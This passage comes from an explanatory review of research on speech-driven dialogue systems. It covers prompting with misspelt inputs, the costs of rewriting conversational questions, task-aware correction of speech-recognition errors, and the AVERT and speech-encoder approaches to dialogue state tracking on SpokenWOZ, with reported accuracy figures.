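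Adding examples to the prompt is simpler than training on them. It helped ChatGPT with misspelt RADDLE sentences, but clean examples brought most of the gain that noisy ones did.

Rewriting a request can also remove information that the model needs. Hu and colleagues had two language models tighten the wording of conversational questions without changing the order of the clauses. Averaged over six tests, scores were 4.6 points lower on the original conversational questions than on the written ones, and 4.5 and 5.1 points lower on the two rewritten versions. The rewriting brought no real benefit, and on programming tasks one rewriter increased the loss from 6.2 points to 11.0. Reasoning didn't help with the most heavily compressed questions either, as Qwen3-8B's loss grew from 27.0 points to 33.5 when it reasoned before answering them. Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools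 to change as little as possible.

Conversational context can help a system correct speech recognition errors. Asano, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI*, used the current state of a cooking or home improvement task to correct these errors. Their method compares the recogniser's possible transcripts with words that fit the task, by meaning and sound. For example, a user in the middle of a recipe is more likely to have said "flour" than "flower". In tests with real users, the method improved recall, the share of errors it corrected, by 34% and F1 by 16%, without changing correct words more often. These figures measure transcript correction, not how many users finished their tasks.

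Developers can also correct the belief state after the tracker produces it. *AVERT* (Lee and Pfister, 2026) does this for SpokenWOZ, the collection of telephone conversations. The speech language model had a JGA of 33.04%, and a second model that edited its output using the transcript raised this to 38.34%. AVERT then compares the values predicted at different turns and checks them against the audio. It can settle disagreements between turns by vote, add a missing value, or replace a value that the recording doesn't support. These steps raised JGA to 40.13% without retraining either model.

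AVERT makes each type of correction only in slots where the corresponding error is common. When Lee and Pfister removed this restriction, voting overwrote correct values, and joint goal accuracy was lower than with the text editor alone.

A larger language model can bring a similar improvement. In *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (2025), a tracker that connects a speech encoder directly to a language model reached 34.66% on SpokenWOZ with a 1-billion-parameter model and 42.17% with a 9-billion-parameter one. The gain was 7.5 points, compared with 7.1 from the text editor and AVERT together. However, the two language models differed in more than size.
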